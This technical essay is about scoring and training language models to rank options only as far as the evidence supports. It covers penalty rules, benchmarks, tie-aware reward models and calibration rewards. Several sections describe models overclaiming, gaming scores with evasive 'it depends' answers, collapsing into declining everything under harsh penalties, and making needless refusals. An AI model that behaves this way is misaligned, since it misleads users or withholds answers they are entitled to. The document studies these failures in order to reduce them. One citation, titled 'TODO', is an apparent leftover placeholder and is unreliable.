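Correctness and completeness are each easy to inflate alone. A model can get perfect correctness by ranking only the most obvious pair, or perfect completeness by ranking every pair at random. Cheng and Hüllermeier point out that raising one usually lowers the other, as long as the model declines to rank the pairs it is least sure of. Two models are easiest to compare at equal completeness, where the one with higher correctness is better.

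Another approach measures how far an answer is from the true ranking. The Kendall distance between two full rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Ronald Fagin and colleagues extended it to rankings with ties, a problem they introduced in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*. As Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, define it, the extended distance is

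pairs in opposite orders + *c* × pairs tied in one ranking but not the other

where *c* is a penalty between 0 and 1. If the grader treats "not separated" as a tie and sets *c* to 1/2, both kettle answers are at a distance of 1 from the truth. If *c* is 1/4, Answer 1 stays at 1 and Answer 2 moves to 1/2.

When the true ranking has no ties, this is the pairwise rule in another form. Setting *c* to 1 − *t* always puts answers in the same order as the marks. Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, reach a matching result for systems that attach several labels to an item and may leave some undecided. If the penalty is *c* for each undecided label and 1 for each wrong one, the system should decide a label only when its chance of being wrong is at most *c*.

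If the penalty *c* were zero, an answer that calls everything tied would be at distance zero from every ranking. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) sets *c* at 1/2 to stop indecision from earning a perfect score, and *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses the same value. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports that Fagin and colleagues proved the measure is a metric, meaning that it behaves like an ordinary distance, only when *c* is at least 1/2. This is because the distance from "K above L" to "L above K" is 1 directly and 2*c* by way of "tied", and a detour shouldn't be shorter than the direct route.

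A grader who compares each answer with one fixed key doesn't need that property. Requiring it would also rule out any threshold above *t* = 0.5, and so any test in which a wrong order loses more marks than a correct order gains. For medical questions, the pairwise marks are the better choice.

Another limit of the Kendall distance is that it needs every option to sit in a tier, and no set of tiers fits the uncorrected results of the laboratory test. Tiers also make it unclear why two options are unordered. In Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods*, for example, items in the same tier can be either tied or incomparable.

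### When "not separated" is the right answer

The kettle example assumes that every pair has a true order. If the right answer is a tie or a trade-off, a zero for "not separated" no longer makes sense, because a model that correctly identifies a trade-off would get the same score as one that misses a clear winner. On a test of only trade-off pairs, the best possible total would be zero, and a model could reach it by replying "it depends" to everything.

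"Not separated" is a claim about the evidence, so a grader can mark it like any other claim. It scores 1 point when it is right and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) when the evidence does rank the pair. A reply that makes no claim, such as "I can't tell what these results show", scores 0. The earlier derivation still holds, because a claim has a positive expected score only when the model is more than *t* sure of it.

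In the laboratory test, A, B and C each beat D after correction for multiple comparisons, but the comparisons among A, B and C are unresolved.

| Answer | Old rule, *t* = 0.5 | Old rule, *t* = 0.75 | New rule, *t* = 0.5 | New rule, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A, B and C beat D, but the test can't separate those three." | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| "A is best, then B, C and D." | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
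| "The test doesn't separate any of them." | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

At *t* = 0.75, the old rule penalizes overclaimed orders but not withheld ones, while the new rule penalizes both equally. A milder version would score a withheld order as zero, but the last answer would then earn 3 points at either threshold, even though it could be written without reading the results.

The grader also needs a key that marks each pair as first option better, second option better, tied, unresolved, or a trade-off. When neither option ranks higher, the reason matters because the user's next step depends on it. Suppose two migraine drugs are a trade-off, but the model answers that the trials are too small to tell which is better. Half a mark seems fair, because the model is right not to rank the drugs, but the patient may wait for more data when they should be thinking about side effects. Calling an unresolved pair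 a tie deserves less, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking when one option may be much better.

Each entry in the key depends on assumptions, which the test's designers should write down:

- **The smallest worthwhile difference.** If a buyer ignores gaps under two points, A no longer clearly beats C, even without the correction for multiple comparisons.
- **The user's priorities.** Drugs P and Q are a trade-off pair when the question says nothing about priorities. With exact scores, P is better once the user gives benefit a weight above 2/3.
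- **The standard of evidence.** The key has to say how sure the evidence must make a reader before a pair counts as ranked. The penalty does a separate job, which is to set how sure a model must be that it has read the evidence correctly.

The key should also record what the evidence in the question supports, even if later research shows which product is better. If that evidence can't separate A and B, a model that picks A has overclaimed, even if A turns out to be better. Some pairs will stay borderline, such as A and C, whose order depends on the correction. Leaving these pairs out of the test or accepting either reading is safer than marking models on a technicality. Pairs that may be incomparable are also poor test questions, since philosophers disagree about which pairs are incomparable, or whether any are.

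### Pairs that contradict each other

A model can follow the *t* rule on every pair and still produce an impossible ranking. Suppose a developer has a model rank three kettles 100 times and states the order of any two kettles when more than 70% of the runs agree on it.

| Ranking | Runs |
|---|---|
| K, L, M | 50 |
| L, M, K | 25 |
| M, K, L | 25 |

K is above L in 75 runs, and L is above M in 75 runs, so both pairs are ranked. K is above M in only 50 runs, so that pair stays unranked. This is inconsistent, because a ranking that puts K above L and L above M must also put K above M.

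A lower threshold can let the model state a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common, each of those orders holds in two thirds of the runs, so at a threshold of 60% the model would state all three. A high enough threshold prevents this when the figures come from complete rankings, because every ranking contradicts at least one order in the loop. The orders in a loop of three can't each hold in more than 2/3 of the runs, and those in a loop of four can't each hold in more than 3/4. These limits don't apply if the model judges each pair in a separate conversation.

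An earlier method by Cheng, Hüllermeier and other colleagues repairs these problems afterwards. It raises the threshold until no loops remain, then adds any orderings that the remaining ones imply. In the kettle example, it would rank K above M, although M came out ahead in half the runs.

Cheng and Hüllermeier avoid the contradictions by fitting a model of whole rankings and calculating the pair probabilities from it. One option is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to full rankings. With strengths of 9, 3 and 1, K beats L 75% of the time and L beats M 75% of the time, as in the 100 runs. But K now has to beat M 90% of the time, so all three orders pass together. Whenever K is stronger than L and L is stronger than M, K is more likely to beat M than to beat L.

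Their other option, the Mallows model, has one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. Cheng and Hüllermeier proved that both models give a consistent partial ranking at any threshold from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. For the Mallows model, the proof needs a condition that most common distances meet. In their experiments, the new approach balanced correctness and completeness better than the earlier method.

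The drawback of this consistency is that both models assume a single underlying ranking. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings fits many language models' choices better. For such a language model, a fitted set of strengths would turn a real conflict, like the even split over K and M, into a clear order.

An assistant that works from one set of test scores doesn't have this problem. If A leads B and B leads C, each by more than the margin of error, then A also clearly beats C, because A's lead over C is the sum of the two leads and the margin of error on it is at most the sum of the two margins. Contradictions are a risk mainly when a model judges pairs by impression.

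Before marking an answer, a grader should add any rankings the answer implies. Otherwise, a model could rank K above L and L above M, label K and M "not separated", and get credit for caution on a pair it has in effect ranked. The answer key should include implied rankings too. If an answer's rankings form a loop, such as K above L, L above M and M above K, they can't all be right, so the grader should report the loop separately as a contradiction.

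### Designing a test

A good test needs both questions that the evidence settles and questions that it doesn't, and the two kinds should look as similar as possible. In one question, product A might score 82 and product D 70, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. A matching question would change only the standard error, to 10 points. The margin of error for the difference between the scores then grows from about 4 points to about 28, so the scores no longer show which product is better. Hosseini and colleagues used matched questions of this kind for preference lists. Without matching, a model might do well by learning that questions about drugs, or long questions, usually have no answer.

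The test should report overclaiming and withholding separately. The overclaim rate is the share of unsettled questions on which the model states an order, and the withholding rate is the share of settled questions on which it fails to state one. Suppose one model overclaims on 40% of unsettled questions and another withholds on 40% of settled ones. If neither makes other mistakes and the test has equal numbers of each kind of question, both are 80% accurate, but they need opposite corrections. The test should also count separately the cases where the model reverses a supported order. With 200 questions of each kind, an error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

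Most users don't offer a menu with "not enough information" on it, and Hosseini and colleagues found that such a menu changes how models answer. The test should therefore let models reply in ordinary prose. A person or a second model can then list what each answer claims about each pair, using the same values as the key plus "no claim". This needs some rules:

- "A is the best" puts A above every other option but doesn't rank the others.
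- A numbered list is an order unless the answer says otherwise.
- "I'd get B, which is £30 cheaper" recommends B without claiming that it performs better than A.
- When the question is "which is best?", silence about two options that have both lost to a third is not a withheld order.

The last rule keeps the test from rewarding long answers. Thirty laptops make 435 pairs, and no shopper wants to read about them all.

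People should check this step on a sample of answers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a similar check that OpenAI ran for a test of its rulebook. The team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one as following or breaking the rules, and checked whether the automatic grader agreed. For rankings, the sample should include overclaiming and evasive answers that sound as polished as the accurate ones.

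Each question should also appear with its options in both orders, since models often favour a particular position. A model that names whichever option comes first hasn't found an order in the evidence. The same precaution applies when a model acts as judge. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals, each in both orders. In 250 of them, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. The researchers reported those pairs separately and left them out of the main ranking, because averaging would have hidden that the judge couldn't separate them. They also counted each pair once, since two verdicts on the same pair aren't independent evidence.

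Wang and colleagues also checked what the judge was responding to. The judge preferred the clean version every time they put an obvious defect into one part of a proposal, and called it a tie when they only reworded the proposal. A ranking test can copy both checks. Changing "the test can't separate A and B" to "A beats B" should lower the answer's score, while rephrasing it without changing the claim should leave the score the same.

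Finally, the test should run both with and without a stated penalty for mistakes. The version with a penalty shows whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty grows. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models did decline more often as the penalty grew, but still not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the answer-twice method, so they would have done better by declining every question. The version without a penalty shows how cautious a model is by default, which matters because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely state a threshold.

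### What existing tests cover

Several published tests cover part of this, but they mostly grade a model's decision whether to answer at all, not its choice of which pairs of options to rank.

AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the closest to the penalty rule. Its main index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, which matches *t* = 0.5. The firm also reports how often a model guesses on questions it doesn't answer correctly.

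A model can have a low guessing rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines most of the others. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half the rest makes 10 mistakes. One that answers 30 correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest makes 7, but leaves 63 questions unanswered. The rate is also measured on questions about single facts, so it doesn't show whether a model that declines to guess a date would also decline to choose between two products that a test can't separate.

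AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, collects questions that a model shouldn't answer directly because they have no known answer, leave out necessary details or rest on a false premise. AbstentionBench reports that training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average. Some of its questions resemble unresolved pairs, and those with missing details resemble trade-offs where the user hasn't stated any priorities. But a reply of "the evidence rules out D and leaves A, B and C" is a partial answer, and a test of whether models abstain has no natural way to score it.

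HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, uses 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. One of its themes, responding under uncertainty, distinguishes uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that would remain. This is close to the difference between asking a patient about their priorities and telling them that no trial has compared the options. But the criteria apply to the whole response, so a score on this theme doesn't show which comparisons a model got wrong.

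OpenAI's Model Spec Evals cover the whole Model Spec, including its rules on honesty and uncertainty. The suite that Guo and Wolfe released has 596 prompts for 225 points, an average of fewer than three each. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median score of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. With so few prompts per rule, the suite can't separately measure, with any precision, how often an assistant claims an order the evidence doesn't support and how often it withholds one the evidence does support.

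RewardBench 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Its Ties section uses questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores and put both well above "brown". The section therefore checks for both overclaiming (scoring one right answer well above another) and withholding (failing to separate right answers from wrong ones). However, it covers only obvious ties. A reward model could pass and still score a confident "A is the best" above an accurate answer that the evidence doesn't rank A against B, and training on those scores would teach an assistant to overclaim.

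## Training models to rank only as far as the evidence goes

Developers can also train a model on the pairwise marks given to its answers. But they usually teach an assistant how to answer by using raters' choices between two replies, which are a cruder signal.

### How a rater's taste becomes a habit

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, describe the usual steps:

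1. The developer fine-tunes a model on good sample answers.
2. The model writes two replies to each prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a number, with higher numbers for the replies that raters picked.
4. The first model trains to write replies that earn high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

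The third step usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compare two replies instead of two treatments. A shortcut called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the first model directly to make picked replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Nothing in these steps checks a reply against the evidence. A rater who doesn't work out the margins of error in the laboratory test can judge "A is the best" and "The test can't separate A, B and C" only by how they read. Even a mild taste can then have a large effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the result that ideal DPO training would reach:

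new odds = old odds × (share of raters who prefer the reply / share who don't)^(1/β)

Here β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose a model at first writes the two replies equally often, and 60% of raters prefer "A is the best". With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of that reply grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model overclaims 98% of the time. With β = 1, it does so 60% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction. If 60% of raters instead prefer "It depends on your needs" to a clear order, the same training pushes the model to withhold the order.

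A forced choice can also create a preference where the rater had none. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of replies about the dancer Ninette de Valois in a widely used training set. GPT-4 had scored both replies 8.5, but the data set listed one as preferred, and that reply ended with "Confidence: 95%". One pair doesn't prove a pattern, but enough labels like this would teach a model that stating high confidence is good in itself.

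### Tied replies and tied options

Two replies can be equally good whether or not the options they discuss are equally good. Raters and developers can easily confuse a tie between replies with a tie between options.

| What tests show | First reply | Second reply | Are the replies equally good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles K and L tie | "K and L work equally well." | "There's no difference between K and L worth paying for." | yes |
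| Kettles K and L tie | "K and L work equally well." | "K is the better kettle." | no, the first is right |
| K beats L | "K is better than L." | "L isn't as good as K." | yes |

A rater who marks the second row as a tie because they think the kettles are equally good has mislabelled it, since the label should compare the replies, and only one of them is right. Training on that label would push the rewards for the right and wrong replies closer together.

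Training methods that allow for ties between replies can avoid favouring one of two sound answers because of its tone, but they don't teach a model to recognise when the options a user asks about, such as two kettles, are tied.

### Reward models that allow ties

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a rater notices a difference only when it is large enough. If *x* and *y* measure the quality of two replies, then

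Pr(X wins) = *x* / (*x* + θ*y*)

Pr(tie) = (θ² − 1)*xy* / ((*x* + θ*y*)(*y* + θ*x*))

A larger θ (theta) means more ties, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary formula. With θ = 3, equally good replies tie half the time. If X is four times as good as Y, X wins 57% of the time, Y wins 8%, and they tie 35% of the time. With the same tie rate for equal replies, Davidson's formula, which the antidepressant ranking used, gives X 44% wins, 11% losses and 44% ties. Unlike Rao–Kupper, it keeps the ratio of wins to losses at four to one.

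Liu and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper model to calculate what happens when raters must pick a winner and settle ties by chance. In the example, X would win 75% of the time, with 57% won outright and about 18% through ties broken in its favor. An ordinary reward model trained on these choices would estimate that X is three times as good as Y, when it is actually four times as good. Random tie-breaking therefore makes the model underestimate real differences. Breaking ties by a shared taste, such as a liking for confident replies, would do more harm because the errors would all favor the same kind of reply.

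When Liu and colleagues corrected for this shrinkage in a very small model, its accuracy at picking the preferred reply rose from 53% to 60%. With a larger model, AI judges favoured the corrected version in 54% to 56% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. The researchers also had two AI models label ties in the same set of more than 160,000 pairs. One found 847 ties and the other found 3,553, so a developer has to decide what counts as a tie before collecting labels.

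Chen and colleagues tested both tie formulas on translation and summarising. For Chinese to English, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. After training, the researchers checked how well each model could tell clear pairs from tied ones on new sentences.

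| Training | Clear pairs correct (%) | Tied pairs correct (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Davidson DPO, clear and tied pairs | 79.6 | 67.9 | 73.8 |

(The first three rows use the Rao–Kupper formula to classify pairs, and the last uses Davidson's.)

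The model trained only on clear pairs was nearly certain that one of two tied translations was better. Training models to recognize ties corrected much of this overconfidence, but they then missed more of the clear differences. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO also made the model's translations and summaries worse. With either tie formula, quality stayed about as high as with clear pairs alone, and the model drifted less from its starting point.

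Guo and colleagues got more mixed results with their own Rao–Kupper version of DPO. On AI-scored data, its accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell from 77.2% to 76.4% when 20% of the pairs were made ties. On human-labelled data, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% when 17% were made ties. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell by more than a percentage point in both cases.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a tie-aware reward model for video generation and reports that ordinary reward models often give quite different rewards to tied videos. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes a model that can output a tie when there are too few comparisons to rank a pair. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish pairs that haven't been compared enough from pairs that are really level.

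### Turning the pairwise score into a reward

To teach a model about tied, unresolved and trade-off options, a developer can reward it for what its answer claims about each pair. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works by comparison. The model writes several answers to one question, a grader marks them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its mark − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

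Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table applies this to the earlier marks for three answers about the laboratory test, with a threshold *t* of 0.75. The first rule always gives "not separated" 0 points, and the second marks it like any other claim.

| Answer | Mark if "not separated" is always 0 | Advantage | Mark if "not separated" is a claim | Advantage |
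|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A, B and C beat D, but the test can't separate those three." | 3 | 1.07 | 6 | 1.41 |
| "A is best, then B, C and D." | −6 | −1.34 | −6 | −0.71 |
| "The test doesn't separate any of them." | 0 | 0.27 | −6 | −0.71 |

Under the first rule, the evasive answer has a positive advantage because the overclaiming answer lowers the group's average. Training would therefore make the evasive answer more common, even though the group contains a much better one. Under the second rule, training would make only the accurate answer more common.

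### When a high threshold teaches a model to withhold everything

Under the second rule, a harsh enough penalty can teach a model to make no claims, because a reply without any still scores 0.

Suppose that at the start of training, a model reads 80% of pairs correctly and can't identify which 20% it gets wrong. With training, it could reach 95%. The table gives the model's average mark on a question with six pairs.

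| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Six claims, 80% right | Six claims, 95% right | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | 3 | 0 |

At 0.75, making claims scores higher than making none from the start, so the model keeps making them and improves. At 0.9, making no claims scores higher, and training makes such answers more common. Once every answer in a group makes no claims, all the marks are 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. It never reaches the accuracy at which claims would have scored 3 points.

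*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment with almost the same numbers. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on school maths problems and earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. About 70% of its answers were right at the start, so the break-even penalty was 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty 1.25 times as large, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only above 75% accuracy. The model passed 75% within 40 training steps and still answered 94% of the problems at the end. With a penalty four times the break-even level, the threshold was 90%. In two runs the model reached only 80% and 77% accuracy, and it stopped answering within 80 steps.

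A model that could identify weak answers could withhold only those. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that the collapse doesn't happen when a policy learns a separate decision for every question. Language models use the same weights for all questions, so what they learn from hard questions can carry over to easy ones.

One remedy is to start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves. Another is to penalise the model for declining to answer when the evidence settles the question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested penalties for declining answerable questions. Without a penalty, the model did best at declining unanswerable questions but answered far fewer answerable ones correctly. A 1-point penalty led to more correct answers and fewer needless refusals than a half-point penalty. For rankings, the equivalent is to give "no claim" a negative score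 on any pair that the evidence ranks.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by having the model state its confidence and rewarding it for being accurate about that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *q* is the stated confidence, and *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

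reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which gives an average of *p*². In the laboratory test, saying "A beats B" with 83% confidence earns 0.69 on average, and saying "B beats A" with 17% confidence earns 0.03. The reward therefore encourages the model both to choose the likelier order and to state its confidence accurately.

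The squared penalty matters because, with a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that averaging the threshold rule over many thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence, *q*. If each threshold *t* has the weight 2(1 − *t*), the result is exactly the RLCR reward, in which a right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one loses *q*². Low thresholds get the most weight, so RLCR penalizes mistakes less than a medical test with *t* = 0.9 would.

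Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table also gives average results on six other question sets the model hadn't trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

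| Model | Right, trained task | Calibration error | Right, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed almost all the miscalibration. On other tasks, it halved the miscalibration, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points. The model also sometimes gave rival answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, like an assistant that is 70% sure A is best and 60% sure B is.

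An RLCR model still answers every question. It would rank A above B with 83% confidence, and someone else would have to decide whether 83% is enough. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

Teaching one model to follow any threshold in its prompt has proved harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model with a threshold *t* chosen at random for each question and stated in the prompt. The model refused about as often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer method for the same problem. If it works for rankings, one assistant could require more confidence to rank operations than to rank kettles.

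### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which matches *t* = 0.5. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with this reward on factual questions. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved documents, including versions trained with other rewards for declining.

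| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Declining costs as much as a mistake | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 for declining | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 for declining | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 for declining | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Giving 0 for declining, instead of treating it as a mistake, halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by about four percentage points. Giving half a point for declining worked less well, because it removed more right answers (6.1 percentage points) than wrong ones (3.6). The loss of right answers from giving 0 was also larger on other questions. Averaged over four tests, including three that the model hadn't trained on, changing the score for declining from a mistake to 0 lowered right answers from 52.2% to 44.4% and wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8%.

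Wei and colleagues also tested questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?". Wrong answers fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% after, mostly because the model got more answers right. It declined only slightly more often than before, which suggests that this training needn't make a model evasive about comparisons. But the test was small, with about 103 questions judging by the percentages. Because every question had a correct answer, the test also doesn't show whether the model would recognise a comparison that the evidence leaves open.

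In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the reward for declining to answer from question to question, based on how confident the model appears across several attempts. Their method made a modest gain over a fixed reward, beating it on 17 of 31 data sets without losing accuracy.

Agreement between a model's attempts is a risky guide to whether its ranking is correct. All four models that Hosseini and colleagues tested chose bundles by their top item almost every time, so a training method that relied on agreement would treat that error as knowledge.

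### What fine-tuning changed in kidney allocation

People disagree about some choices because of values, not facts. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Given "flip a coin" as a third answer, people chose it regularly and models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

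In a related test, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health and drinking habits. This is the same mistake as choosing a bundle by its top item.

The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on choices by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights. With the coin flip as an option, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45% of the test decisions to 66%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 64%.

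Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but they were poor at predicting when a person would be undecided. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Part of that mismatch may be unavoidable. Two people can respond differently to the same pair of patients, so no model could predict every coin flip from the patients' details alone. With product tests, a developer can calculate which pairs the results leave unresolved, so training examples needn't depend on one person's hesitation. A coin flip is also a poor example of how to answer a trade-off question, because it hides the reasons for choosing either patient. A better training answer would give those reasons by explaining which priority favours which patient.

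### Where training questions could come from

Developers can build training examples from the estimates and intervals in published meta-analyses, but they shouldn't copy the final rankings. Even the ties from Evrenoglou and colleagues' treatment-choice criterion include unresolved pairs. It is safer to compare each pair's interval with the smallest worthwhile difference and label the pair ranked, tied or unresolved. Pairs where one option is clearly better, but perhaps not by enough to matter, are best left out. A model could also earn rewards by remembering, for example, that escitalopram usually does well, so developers should replace drug names with letters and change the numbers.

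Product tests are closer to what shoppers ask about, but most published tables give scores without margins of error, so nobody can calculate which products' scores reliably differ. A developer could pay a laboratory to test several units of each product and share every measurement.

Synthetic questions are the easiest training data to produce. A program can invent scores and standard errors, or several measures and a user's weights, and work out the correct partial ranking for each question. Hosseini and colleagues chose questions that standard algorithms can solve quickly. The possible ways of filling a gap in a preference list are few enough to list, so the researchers could also identify which assumption a model had used. A reward could therefore give credit to an answer that states its assumption, such as "P, if benefit matters most", and none to "P" alone.

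The mix of questions matters as much as the source. If 90% of the pairs in the training set are unresolved, a model that calls every pair unresolved averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per pair at *t* = 0.75. If half are unresolved, the same model loses an average of 1 point per pair. No single label should be right for more than a share *t* of the pairs, so that a model can't score above zero by giving every pair the same label.

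### Does the training carry over?

None of these experiments trained a model on partial rankings, so the evidence on whether their results would carry over to partial rankings is indirect. In one encouraging result, the TruthRL model was trained only on factual questions, but its wrong answers on school maths fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Imitation did much worse on the same maths test. Wei and colleagues also collected the questions a model got wrong in all 256 attempts and trained it to copy the answer "I don't know" for them. On the maths problems, that model declined 91.3% of the time and got only 2.4% right. It had learned to say the phrase almost everywhere, much as the kidney models learned to flip coins in the wrong places. In the RLCR experiments, a version that first imitated another model's written doubts about 500 maths solutions was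 better calibrated on new subjects but less accurate, getting 43.8% right against 50.9% without the imitation.

These results favour training with rewards over training models to copy hedges. But the models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, and the largest current models may respond differently.

A shopper who asks for the best kettle supplies no scores or standard errors, so the assistant has to find them. A model trained only on prompts that contain tables of results might learn to answer "nobody has tested these" whenever the table is missing. The training set should include short, casual questions that require a search, including some where the search finds a clear winner. To check whether the training carries over to new subjects, a developer could train the model on questions about drugs and school interventions, then test it on plain-prose questions about household products.

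### Would a prompt be enough?

Training is expensive and can damage other abilities, but anyone can add "Rank only the pairs that the evidence separates" to a prompt and remove it if it fails. *Abstain-R1* gives some support for prompting. Adding worked examples to the prompt of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined from 56.9% to 66.2%, and doubled the share of replies that correctly explained what was wrong or missing to about 60%. The model did slightly worse on answerable questions, with needless refusals rising from 11.5% to 15.0% and accuracy falling by about one point.

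Other evidence is less favourable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) collects several findings:

- GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the prompt set a threshold of only 10% confidence.
- An explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made Llama 3 8B stop answering most questions.
- An instruction to abstain changed how often models declined more than the size of the penalty did.

A prompt can thus make a model more cautious, but it gives little control over how much. Hosseini and colleagues found the same with rankings, where a general warning improved answers to open questions but worsened answers to settled ones.

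Damani and colleagues compared prompting with training. When they prompted a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip that analysis.

Training hasn't solved the problem of control either, since the model that was given a random threshold with every training question ignored it. When the evidence is a table of scores and errors, the easiest fix may be a short program that calculates which pairs of options the scores separate and gives the model the result, rather than a general prompt or training. A program is less useful for trade-offs, because it can just as easily build in an unstated assumption about the user's priorities. Training can add the most on those questions, but a developer should first measure how well a prompt handles them.
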